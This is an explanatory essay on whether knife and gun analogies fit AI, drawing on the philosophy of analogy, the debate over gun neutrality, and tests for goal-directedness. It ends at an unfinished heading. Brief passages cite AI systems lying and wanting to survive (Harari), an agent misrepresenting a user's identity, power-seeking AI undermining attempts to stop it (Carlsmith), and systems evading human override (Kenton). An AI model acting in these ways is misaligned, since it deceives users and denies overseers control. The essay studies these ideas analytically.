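# The passive-artifact assumption: technology analogies and AI systems that act

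## What is a technology analogy, and what makes one valid?

A technology analogy is an argument that something known about an established technology also holds for a newer one. Politicians, engineers and journalists often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with guns, electricity, cars and nuclear weapons, and draw conclusions about whom to regulate, whom to blame and how much to worry. These analogies are appealing because AI is unfamiliar and changes quickly, while societies have had decades or centuries to learn how the older technologies behave.

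At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued against comparing AI to a simple tool. A person can use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, he said, and the choice belongs to the person. He called AI "a knife that can decide by itself", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). His argument relies on the fact that an ordinary knife decides nothing, which is so obvious that people rarely state it. His claim that AI differs from knives in this respect is open to dispute, and at Davos he offered little evidence for it beyond asserting that AI systems have learned to lie and can acquire a will to survive.

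Later in the session, Harari compared AI to mercenaries. In a story he called part myth and part history, Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. Harari said that rulers understand this danger with hired soldiers but overlook it when they plan to have AI fight their wars. A minister who thinks of AI as a knife will ask who is holding it, while one who thinks of it as a mercenary will ask whether it will stay loyal. Choosing between the two comparisons requires some account of what makes an analogy good.

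### Source, target and the conclusion carried over

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the source and the less familiar one the target. In the basic form of the argument, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might support life, since they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Reid's premises were true, but no argument of this form guarantees its conclusion.

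In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A heart can be analogous to a pump though the two look nothing alike.

Analogies also differ in how strongly they are meant to support a conclusion. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the likeness between a breeder's selection and selection in nature made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough reason to test it against the facts. People who compare AI with older technologies often want stronger support than that. Someone who tells a parliament that AI is like a knife usually wants to influence a vote, and an analogy that only suggests a line of research cannot justify that vote.

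### Why counting resemblances fails

The simplest test of an analogy is to count the properties the two cases share. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *A System of Logic* (1843) that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. He reasoned that if, after much observation, one thing agrees with another in nine out of ten known properties, the odds are nine to one that it shares a further one. Mill attached conditions, including that the observer know both cases well, and he regarded analogy mainly as a signpost towards more rigorous inquiry.

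Counting shared properties has sometimes worked. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. He asked whether lightning also had a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal, and called for an experiment.

But by this method, far too many analogies count as valid. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", said of lines. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer from these shared properties that lines of the same length do too.

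A similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which lends some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, because cold works against life in both places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no rule for judging analogies will work unless it takes relevance into account, and relevance depends on the subject. Comparisons between AI and knives have the same problem. Companies make both, cooks use both, and both can do harm, but listing more similarities like these doesn't help determine whether AI is dangerous only in bad hands.

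### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha, the University of British Columbia philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, sets out what he calls the articulation model in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). Whoever offers an analogy must first state how the source's known features are connected to the feature to be carried over. That connection may be causal, logical or explanatory. The features it depends on are the critical factors, and the next step is to look for their counterparts in the target. At least one critical factor must be known to have a counterpart there. If any is known to lack one, that is a critical disanalogy, and it defeats the argument however many other resemblances there are.

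Bartha gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests the conjecture that of all boxes with a given total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. The articulation model begins with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, and x + y = c is constant, then the area is x(c − x). Its maximum is where c − 2x = 0, so x = c/2 and the sides are equal. This proof uses a formula for area, a constant sum and a test for maxima, and a box has a counterpart for each: a volume xyz, a constant sum x + y + z = c, and a test for maxima in two variables. So the conjecture is plausible, and working it through gives x = y = z = c/3, a cube.

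Bartha claims only that an analogy that passes his test has a plausible conclusion. Such a conclusion deserves investigation, which may still refute it.

### Norton's material theory and the mountains of the Moon

The philosopher of science John Norton gives up the search for a general test. His *The Material Theory of Induction* concerns inductive arguments, whose premises support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. A deductive argument can be valid by its form alone, so "if A then B" and "A" together imply "B", whatever A and B are. Norton holds that inductive arguments have no such universal form, and that each inductive conclusion is justified by some particular fact about its subject.

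He supports this by citing past attempts to repair the simple form of analogy. In 1936 the logician George Joyce added the condition that the shared feature must be causally connected with the inferred one. Nineteenth-century physicists met that condition when they reasoned that light, being a wave, must travel in a medium, the ether, as sound and water waves do. In sound and water, wave motion is causally connected with the medium. But physicists largely abandoned the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

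Norton's example of an analogy that worked is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the Moon, published in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark side of the waxing Moon, ahead of the boundary with the lit part, then grow and join the lit part as it advanced. On Earth, the rising sun strikes mountain peaks while the plains below are still in shadow, so he inferred that the bright points were peaks.

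Galileo then used geometry to calculate the peaks' height. A ray of sunlight that grazes the Moon at the boundary and continues straight to a peak forms one side of a right-angled triangle. If R is the Moon's radius, d the distance from the boundary to the peak and h the peak's height, then (R + h)² = R² + d². Galileo saw some peaks light up at about a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the boundary. That makes d about R/10 and h about half a percent of R, or roughly five miles if the Moon's radius is a thousand miles. He gave the more cautious figure of four miles, which Norton judges a good match for modern measurements.

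Galileo's inference from Earth to the Moon depends on the fact that the moving dark patches on the Moon are shadows, formed by straight rays of sunlight just as shadows on Earth are. Norton calls this the fact of analogy. A plainer name is "licensing fact", meaning a fact, true of both source and target, that entitles one to carry a conclusion from the first to the second. Norton shows that the similarity between Earth and Moon adds little to the argument. Galileo could as well have mentioned a person turning their head towards a lantern in a dark room, whose nose catches the light before the rest of the face. Once the licensing fact is accepted, the mountains and their heights follow by deduction, so all the risk lies in accepting it. Galileo did take that risk, because he himself conjectured that a dense substance might surround the Moon and affect light there, and he had to assume that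 it did not bend sunlight enough to produce the bright points as mirages.

The same Moon supplies a failed analogy for contrast. Its broad depressions resemble the Earth's seas, and they contain no water.

If a fact justifies an analogy, people can also measure where the analogy holds. Engineers have done this with the Reynolds analogy, which holds that a fluid in a pipe loses momentum to the wall by the same process that carries its heat there. This gives the equation f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St (the Stanton number) measures heat transfer. Experiments showed that the equation holds approximately for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids and for smooth (laminar) flow. Whether the Reynolds analogy is a good one therefore depends on the fluid and how it is flowing.

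Bartha accepts Norton's reading of Galileo but objects that this approach fits only some cases. Often nobody knows the licensing fact beforehand, because the analogy is what leads people to look for it. Some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that atoms give off light at fixed frequencies much as a tuning fork gives off a tone, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. The guess failed, but it was reasonable to pursue. Bartha concludes that Norton would have to reject many respectable analogies.

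The objection holds for research, where a wrong guess wastes some laboratory time. It has less force against a technology analogy offered as a reason for a law or a verdict, because people mean to act on that conclusion at once, and it is fair to ask them for the fact that supports it. Bartha's procedure remains the best way to find that fact, because explaining why the conclusion is true of the source identifies a candidate.

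### The fact behind the knife

Suppose someone applies to AI the saying that a knife is only as dangerous as its holder. The knife is the source of the analogy and AI is the target. The conclusion carried over is that the danger depends on the user's intentions and skill, so sensible policy concentrates on users. The saying is roughly true of knives, though it exaggerates, since a sharper blade cuts deeper in the same hand. The slogan "guns don't kill people" is open to a similar objection. The saying is roughly true because a knife left in a drawer cuts nobody, and a knife in use moves only as the holder moves it and stops when the holder stops.

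The licensing fact is that a person makes every decision on which the harm depends. The knife's steel and price are irrelevant. As with Galileo's lantern, one can change the source and see whether the analogy still works. It would work as well with a hammer or a length of rope, but not with a guard dog, which may bite a visitor while its owner is asleep. The licensing fact does not hold for Harari's mercenaries either, which accounts for the difference between his two comparisons. A passive artifact is a thing for which the fact is fully true. The term covers four separate properties: inertness, goal-lessness, predictability and non-resistance to control. The passive-artifact assumption is the premise, usually unstated, that AI is a passive artifact.

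Whether the premise is true depends on what "AI" refers to. Training a model produces a set of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Weights stored on a disk do nothing, and the comparison with a knife in a drawer is exact for a file that nobody runs. The weights produce behaviour only when someone loads them into software that feeds them an input and computes the result. A developer can then connect the output to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code, and return the tools' results to the model as new input. This cycle can repeat many times without human intervention.

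An AI agent is a system of this last kind. It connects an AI model to tools so that it can plan and carry out many steps towards an outcome with little human input. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, defines agency by what a system can do, leaving aside whether it has experiences. The system must generate actions towards some objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat acts on temperature readings but fails the other two conditions, so the paper excludes it. The paper ranks a language model without tools above a thermostat, because the model has learned associations between prompts and responses and adjusts to the conversation so far, and it ranks a human being higher still.

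In the systems that Miehling and colleagues describe, a human user supplies the initial task, clarifies it when necessary and approves any actions that need approval. The agent chooses the means, but the goal comes from the user. A defender of the knife analogy can reasonably point out that a human decision starts the process. But the analogy is valid only if a person makes every decision on which the harm depends, and the agent's choice of means can cause harm. Miehling and colleagues cite an experiment in a simulated workplace in which an agent could not find the user it was looking for, so it gave another user that person's name. A person had set the task, but no person decided on the renaming, so the knife analogy does not hold for that step.

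## What does "guns don't kill people" claim, and is it right about guns?

The National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, opposes gun control with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* summarises this as the view that guns are innocent means, and all that matters is who uses them and why. People make the same point when they say that a knife is only as dangerous as its holder.

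People who repeat the slogan may mean that guns carry no values, so only their uses are good or bad; that guns make no causal difference, because a killer without one would have killed anyway; or that guns do not choose, because a person decides whether to fire, when and at whom. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, even if guns were designed for an evil purpose and caused thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, people would still choose when to fire them.

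Comparisons between guns and AI depend mainly on the claim about choice, which is also the fact that justifies the saying about knives. Philosophers, however, have argued mostly about values.

### Pitt's defence of neutrality

The value-neutrality thesis is the view that artifacts can't be good or bad in themselves, though their uses can. Many people take it for granted, but few philosophers defend it explicitly. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, names the American philosopher Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Pitt's 2014 essay uses a shortened form of the gun slogan as its title.

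Pitt starts by defining a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, an endorsement that motivates them to act. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, find three arguments in the rest of his discussion.

One of Pitt's arguments is that an artifact would have to embody too many values. Every human decision reflects values, and many people make many decisions in designing and building a thing, so it would embody all their values, including conflicting ones. Users add more. The football stadium at Virginia Tech, Pitt's university, means prestige to the president and a step towards a professional career to the players, while others may think it has no place at a university. Choosing one of these as the stadium's value would be arbitrary.

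Pitt also argues that nobody can find the values in the object. His example is the low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly designed to keep buses, and therefore poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Pitt asks where the racism is, since he sees only a number for the overpass's height on the blueprint, and bricks and pavement in the finished road. He also asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Even if values are a special kind of property that no physical measurement can detect, he argues, nobody can say where in the bridge that property is, so talk of values is only a metaphor.

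Pitt's remaining argument concerns motives. He suspects that people who blame artifacts want to escape blame themselves. "Machines don't make you do anything", he writes, and a person who chooses to use a machine cannot blame the machine. This argument assumes that a gun by itself does nothing, a premise that a reader could accept while rejecting Pitt's theory of values.

Pitt's conclusion is more modest than the slogan. He mainly argues that even if artifacts embody human values, they embody so many that saying so tells us nothing significant.

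### Can an object carry a value?

Pitt warned against settling the question by definition, but Costa and Andrade object that he does so himself. If a value is a motivating state of mind, no bridge could have one, whatever its history. They also accuse him of confusing an artifact's use with its function. Someone can throw a chair in a fight, but the chair is still for sitting on. People can admire an F-16 fighter for its engineering, as Pitt points out, but it is still a warplane.

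In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller proposes a test based on an artifact's physical features. Under this test, an artifact embodies a value if some function reflects that value, certain features are necessary to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there. The furnaces in Nazi death camps had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they mixed the ashes of different people, which no ordinary crematorium would do.

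Pitt complains that finding values in artifacts is trivial because every human decision involves values. Miller also answers this complaint, arguing that values built into a structure outlast the opinions of its builders. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but making it accessible now would mean digging up much of it.

Miller's test gives no clear answer for most guns. A hunting rifle's barrel and trigger have several reasonable justifications, so the rifle doesn't pass it. This doesn't show that the rifle is neutral, since Miller offers the test only as one sufficient condition for embodying a value.

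Heyndels agrees that neutrality is false but finds parts of Miller's case against Pitt unconvincing. Miller argued that a value can be present without being identifiable, using the example of a blind admirer of archery who cannot recognise a good archer. Heyndels replies that she might recognise one by other means, and that a value is identifiable if people with the right skills can find it. For example, whether a social network's code boosts its owner's posts is a discoverable fact, even if only a programmer can discover it from the code.

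Heyndels argues that Pitt's real mistake is to treat artifacts as mere physical objects. You couldn't tell from a complete physical description of a hammer whether it was a good or a broken one. You would also need to know its function, and researchers can investigate functions. In the dispute over Moses's overpasses, for example, both sides treat his purpose as something that records can confirm or refute. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the overpasses famous in 1980 with evidence from a biography of Moses, and the sociologist Bernward Joerges later challenged that evidence. If such research shows that an artifact has a morally good or bad function, it has also identified a value.

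Heyndels also points out that defenders of the neutrality thesis, including Pitt, say artifacts *cannot* embody moral values, so a single possible counterexample refutes the thesis. The gas chambers are enough, and critics don't have to show that hammers embody values too. Someone could retreat to saying that artifacts embody conflicting values that always cancel out, but Heyndels doubts that anyone could make sense of such a calculation.

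This refutation removes the general reason for thinking guns carry no values, but it doesn't prove that they do. Heyndels ascribes a moral value to an artifact when its designer's purpose and most of its later uses deserve the same moral verdict. An Olympic target pistol and an infantry rifle will probably get different verdicts, and the verdict on the rifle depends on what one thinks of war. So people have to settle the question separately for each kind of gun.

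None of these arguments shows that a gun selects its targets. In every example, the value comes from a designer's purpose, users, or neglect of the people affected. Heyndels says nobody should use the idea of value-laden technology to shift responsibility to "non-human agency".

### What a gun adds to a shooting

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, describe a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to blow up a city. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it doesn't, nobody is hurt. The person, the intention and the finger movement are the same in both cases, so the bomb makes the difference. A loaded and an unloaded gun differ in the same way.

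The literal claim that guns make no causal difference is false, and few people hold it. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Latour?*, a course page from the University of Twente, explains that opponents of gun control see a gun as an efficient way of doing what other things could also do. Evidence for this claim about substitution has to come from studies of what people do when they cannot get a gun. The claim is least plausible when the attacker is weak or the victim is far away.

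A gun may also affect the person who carries it. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman and the adversary into a potential victim. Miller reports that he carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and that it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada's account of carrying a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx. Canada felt like a superhero and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller concludes that arguments from experience may fail to persuade people whose experience was different. However, the two accounts are compatible if a gun's effect depends on the setting, since Miller carried his in the military and Canada carried his on dangerous streets.

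An ethics essay from Santa Clara University accepts that people do the killing and adds that guns can get them used to killing. Its author rightly sees no contradiction. Canada felt tempted by his gun, but he would have been the one to decide whom to shoot.

### Bridges, gunmen and pens

Some critics go further and say that artifacts share in the action itself. Winner's overpasses seem at first a good example, because a low bridge keeps people out even when no official is there to turn them away. If the disputed history is true, the bridges still hinder bus passengers long after Moses's death.

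But the bridge stops any vehicle that is too tall, whoever is inside. Pitt imagines bus makers responding with lower buses, so that the passengers reach the beach after all, and offers this as a reason to doubt that the bridge embodies racism. It is better evidence that the bridge has no goal. Moses may have built his purpose into the bridge, but the bridge would have stayed the same when the lower buses arrived, while an official determined to keep those passengers away would have tried something else.

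Miller uses the overpasses to argue against Pitt's remark that machines don't make anyone do anything. He adds that a wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk around it. He is right that objects can force people to change their plans, but the wall does this by removing an option, and the neighbours decide what to do instead.

In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), the French sociologist Bruno Latour wanted to "give activity back to objects", as the abstract puts it. He rejected both the idea that the gun does the killing and the idea that it is a neutral tool. FutureLearn explains his reasoning with the example of an angry person who wants revenge but is too weak to take it, so the person's "program of action" is blocked. A gun has a program too, which is its function of shooting. When the two combine, they form a new "actant", Latour's word for anything that plays a part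 in an action, and their joint program is to kill. The combination changes both the person and the gun.

Latour's argument is a good answer to anyone who insists that either the gun or the gunman must be solely responsible for the result. But it doesn't show that the gun shares in the choice, because he deliberately uses "program of action" for both human intentions and the functions of artifacts, which leaves out the difference between them. The gun changes what the person can do, and perhaps how far the person is willing to go, but in Latour's own example the angry person has already picked the victim before reaching for the gun.

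Verbeek's theory of technological mediation is that tools shape how people see the world and how they act in it. When someone is shot, he writes, agency lies in "the assembly of both" gun and shooter. Peterson and Spahn reconstruct his argument from three premises: artifacts actively shape people's lives, humans and technologies no longer exist separately, and technologies have an intentionality of their own. He concludes that moral agency is spread over both humans and technologies. Part of his evidence for intentionality is that a fountain pen is slow and gives the writer time to think a sentence over, whereas a word processor makes it easy to rewrite.

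Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises. Solar-powered satellites would continue to exist for decades if humanity died out, so humans and technologies do exist separately in the plain sense. A path through an Alpine valley also encourages people to go one way, but nobody thinks the path intends anything. They grant that artifacts have large and often unforeseeable effects on people's lives, but insist that the artifacts "are passive" and that the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell them.

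Their point about the Alpine path is convincing. Crediting the designer with all the activity is less convincing, since they mention that the telephone began as a device for the hard of hearing. Its inventor didn't decide what it became, but the people who found new uses for it did, so the decisions were still human. Verbeek himself wrote, in a 2005 book that Peterson and Spahn quote, that things do not have intentions and cannot be responsible for what they do.

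### Agents, or only options?

In 2009, the philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers sought a middle position, holding that artifacts matter morally without being responsible for anything. Their central term is the "action scheme", the set of actions open to a person in a situation, some more attractive than others. Mobile phones added new ways to keep in touch with distant relatives, and may have created a reason to do so. In these terms, a gun adds shooting to the options of someone in a quarrel and makes killing easier. On this account, people who design and sell things have a duty to give others good options.

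Peterson and Spahn raise three objections to Illies and Meijers' suggestion that a situation is morally better if people have an option to do good that they would otherwise lack. First, they argue that the Nazis' crimes would have been no better if a less painful gas had been available and they had left it unused. Second, they argue that actions can be right or wrong but sets of actions cannot, just as a set of green books is not itself green. Third, they argue that a storm or a new volcanic island also changes a sailor's options, so the theory fails to explain what is special about technology.

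The example of the unused gas is persuasive against judging a situation by its options alone, but it does not refute the modest point that making a harmful option easy to take can be wrong. If a storm can change people's options without choosing anything, so can a gun, and evidence that guns change people's options is therefore not evidence that guns act.

Peterson and Spahn defend what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artifacts are never moral agents and never responsible for their effects, but sometimes change the moral evaluation of an action, as the bomb in the suitcase does. Despite the name, they concede much of what critics of neutrality want. They still disagree with Illies and Meijers about whether sets of options can be good or bad, but neither side thinks that a gun chooses its target.

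The slogan is right that guns do not choose. A gun that goes off when dropped may kill someone, but it didn't decide to. Who should be legally responsible for such a death is a separate question. People who use the slogan are wrong to infer that only the person with the gun matters, because a legislator who thinks guns make killing easier has a reason to restrict them without believing that they have a will.

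Pitt writes about machines in general, and Peterson and Spahn about technologies in general, but their examples are roads, pens, cameras, telephones and bombs, none of which adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome. Heyndels is more careful. He mainly discusses things that people make on purpose, notes that AI systems might develop technologies of their own, and leaves open whether some human creation might one day count as a full member of the moral community.

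## What does it mean to call an artifact passive?

Writers who disagree about whether guns carry values mostly agree that guns are passive, but the word can mean several things. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper on control in animals and machines, calls behaviour passive when the object supplies none of the energy, as when someone throws a stone. By that definition a gun is active, since the powder drives the bullet and the finger only releases it. Yet the paper also uses the gun as an example of a machine with no purpose of its own, because a person can fire it at random. So people who say that a gun only does what its owner decides can't mean that it supplies no energy.

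That remark relies on the four properties of a passive artifact: inertness, goal-lessness, predictability and non-resistance to control. A thing can have some of them and lack others, so each needs its own definition and test.

### Inertness

A thing is inert if it affects the world only while a person is operating it. The test is whether its effects continue after all human input is withdrawn. A knife left on a table is inert by this test, but a wound clock is not, because it keeps running until its spring unwinds.

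This test should count only effects that are still undetermined when the person stops acting. Almost everything would fail the strictest version, since a bullet flies on after the finger has left the trigger and a dropped hammer keeps falling. In those cases the person has already settled what will happen. Someone who lights a fire with a match and goes home has settled much less, because the fire's path depends on the wind and the dry grass.

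A thing can fail this test without having any purpose. Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives the example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and hard to contain but isn't trying to spread.

### Goal-lessness

A thing is goal-less if it does not adjust its behaviour to reach a particular outcome when circumstances change. The test is to block its usual path to an outcome and see whether it finds another.

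The psychologist William James described this contrast in 1890, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds a way round. James also compares air bubbles with a frog at the bottom of a pail. Under an upturned jar of water, the bubbles rise and stay trapped, but the frog explores until it has swum back down, round the rim and up to the air.

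A good obstacle is one that a thing can get past only by first moving away from the outcome, as the frog does when it swims down. Water running downhill will go around a stone, which looks like finding another path, but it stops in a hollow even if climbing an inch would let it run on to the sea.

A single detour is weak evidence of a goal. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, set off by many different sights and smells. Its movements have nothing special in common physiologically, but they all get it food. A thermostat has one trigger and one response, so a description of its switch leaves nothing out. Still, if someone opens a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and brings the room back to the set temperature, so by the definition used here it has a goal, though a minimal one.

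### Predictability

A thing is predictable if a competent operator can say in advance what it will do with a given input. To test this, an operator writes down forecasts for a range of inputs, including unfamiliar ones, and compares them with what happens. The operator has to be competent because a novice could guess wrong about even a predictable lathe.

How predictable an artifact is depends on how detailed the forecasts are. A croupier can forecast that a roulette ball will land on a number, but not which one. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between outputs and actions. An image generator will produce a picture, though nobody can say exactly what it will look like. An AI agent asked for a research report might use different sources from the ones the user specified, so its actions are hard to forecast as well as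 its words. When the question is about harm, the forecasts should concern actions, because an odd picture is usually a smaller problem than an email that nobody expected the system to send.

### Non-resistance to control

A thing is non-resistant if it does not adapt to counter attempts to stop it, change it or take it back. The test is to try to stop it, preferably in several ways, and see whether it adapts.

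Whether an artifact is passive is a separate question from whether it is hard to stop. A boulder rolling down a hill may flatten every fence in its way, but it doesn't change course to avoid fences or learn from breaking them, so an engineer who knows its weight and speed can work out how strong a wall has to be. A fox may be easy to stop with a fence today and get in tomorrow by digging underneath, so whoever guards the hens has to think about how the fox will respond to each repair.

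Carlsmith makes the same distinction between kinds of disaster. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown can be enormous, but it "remains passive". A capable system seeking power against people's wishes would work to undermine their attempts to stop it. He considers pathogens and computer viruses closer to such a system than contamination is, though he thinks they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

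### Goals as sensitivity to consequences

The blocking test leaves room for argument about what counts as finding another path. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more exactly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation) if its actions had different consequences.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. This has probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.30, so going right is better.

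If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The mouse should also go left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, because the mouse will probably slide to the side opposite the one it chose.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure. The experimenter changes how one part of the world depends on another, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes. To tell the goal from a means to it, the experimenter cuts the link between the two. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adjust to changes in the ice. This would show that its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese.

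The procedure excludes things that are useful by luck. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe. A thermostat is also excluded, because it can compensate for an open window but not for a change in what its own actions do. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold.

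Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater cooled the room. They say the same of most AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it is frozen once training ends.

Counting the designers as part of the system doesn't help decide whether an artifact is passive, because even a knife would then be part of an agent. A cutler who found that thicker blades cut better would make thicker blades. AI training is a harder case because much of the adjustment is automatic and no person decides on each change. Even a language model whose weights are frozen can adjust to the conversation so far, as Miehling and colleagues noted.

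The verdict also depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the modeller leaves out the real goal but includes something that leads to it, their method will label that thing as the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same. It proposes a continuous measure instead, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal.

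### Goals as the better explanation

Often nobody can rewire the heater or move the cheese, and an observer has only a record of what a system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a method for such cases. It compares two kinds of description. To describe a system as a device, one states which output follows from which input. To describe it as an agent, one states what it is trying to achieve and works out what it would do to achieve it. The observer gives each description a prior probability of one half and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

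P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose someone blocks a small robot's usual route to its charger, and the robot gets there through another room. An observer gives this detour a probability of 0.9 if the robot is steering towards the charger, and 0.3 if it is only following a mechanical rule for turning. If the observer considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the probability that the robot is steering towards the charger is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

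The answer depends on the prior. If an observer started with a probability of 0.1 that the robot had a goal, their probability after the same detour would be (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25. More evidence reduces the disagreement. If the robot made a second, independent detour with the same likelihoods, the first observer's probability would rise from 0.75 to 0.9 and the second's from 0.25 to 0.5.

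Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter moved a triangle. The device description assumes the triangle can react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while the agent description assumes it is heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives each description's misfit score, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower score means a better explanation.

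| What the triangle did | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Verdict and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, 1.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, 0.92 |

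A rule about turning at walls explains the wall-following triangle's moves better than a desire to avoid walls, though casual observers might say it had that desire. The slow route to the balloon shows that a system can count as pursuing a goal even when it does so badly.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids like this one. Kenton and colleagues' more basic objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does. It may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock does exactly what an agent trying to block the pipe would do.

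The two accounts also disagree about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Part of it is a network that picks moves without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues say that the network can naturally be described as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a long list of its numerical weights. But if someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep playing for more territory, so it would fail the test in *Discovering Agents*. An opponent should assume that the network is playing to win, but finding out how it would behave in changed conditions requires testing it in those conditions.

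### How the four properties are related

Adaptive resistance requires a goal. If a thing changes its behaviour in whatever way keeps it running despite each new attempt to stop it, it is steering towards an outcome, either its own continued running or something that its running helps to bring about. Bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic are not a counterexample, because natural selection changes the population over generations, while a single bacterium need not change at all. The adaptation belongs to the population, just as the thermostat's adaptation belongs to its designers.

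A system can have a goal without resisting human control. A Go program plays to win, but it won't try to stop anyone from unplugging it in the middle of a game, because its model of the world covers only the board. Even a system that takes human control into account won't necessarily resist it. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose chosen actions a human can override, and find that the best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. Depending on its goal and options, a system might evade the human or choose actions that still work after an override.

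Something can be unpredictable without having a goal or offering resistance. The randomly moving triangle's individual steps were impossible to predict, yet the analysis favoured calling it a device. A goal can even make some predictions easier. A beginner facing a strong chess program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win.

Whether an artifact is inert is also separate from whether it has a goal. Contamination spreads without a goal, and a chess program has a goal during a game but may do nothing between games. So evidence about one property can't simply replace evidence about the others, except that adaptive resistance is also evidence of a goal.

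### Are goals only a way of describing behaviour?

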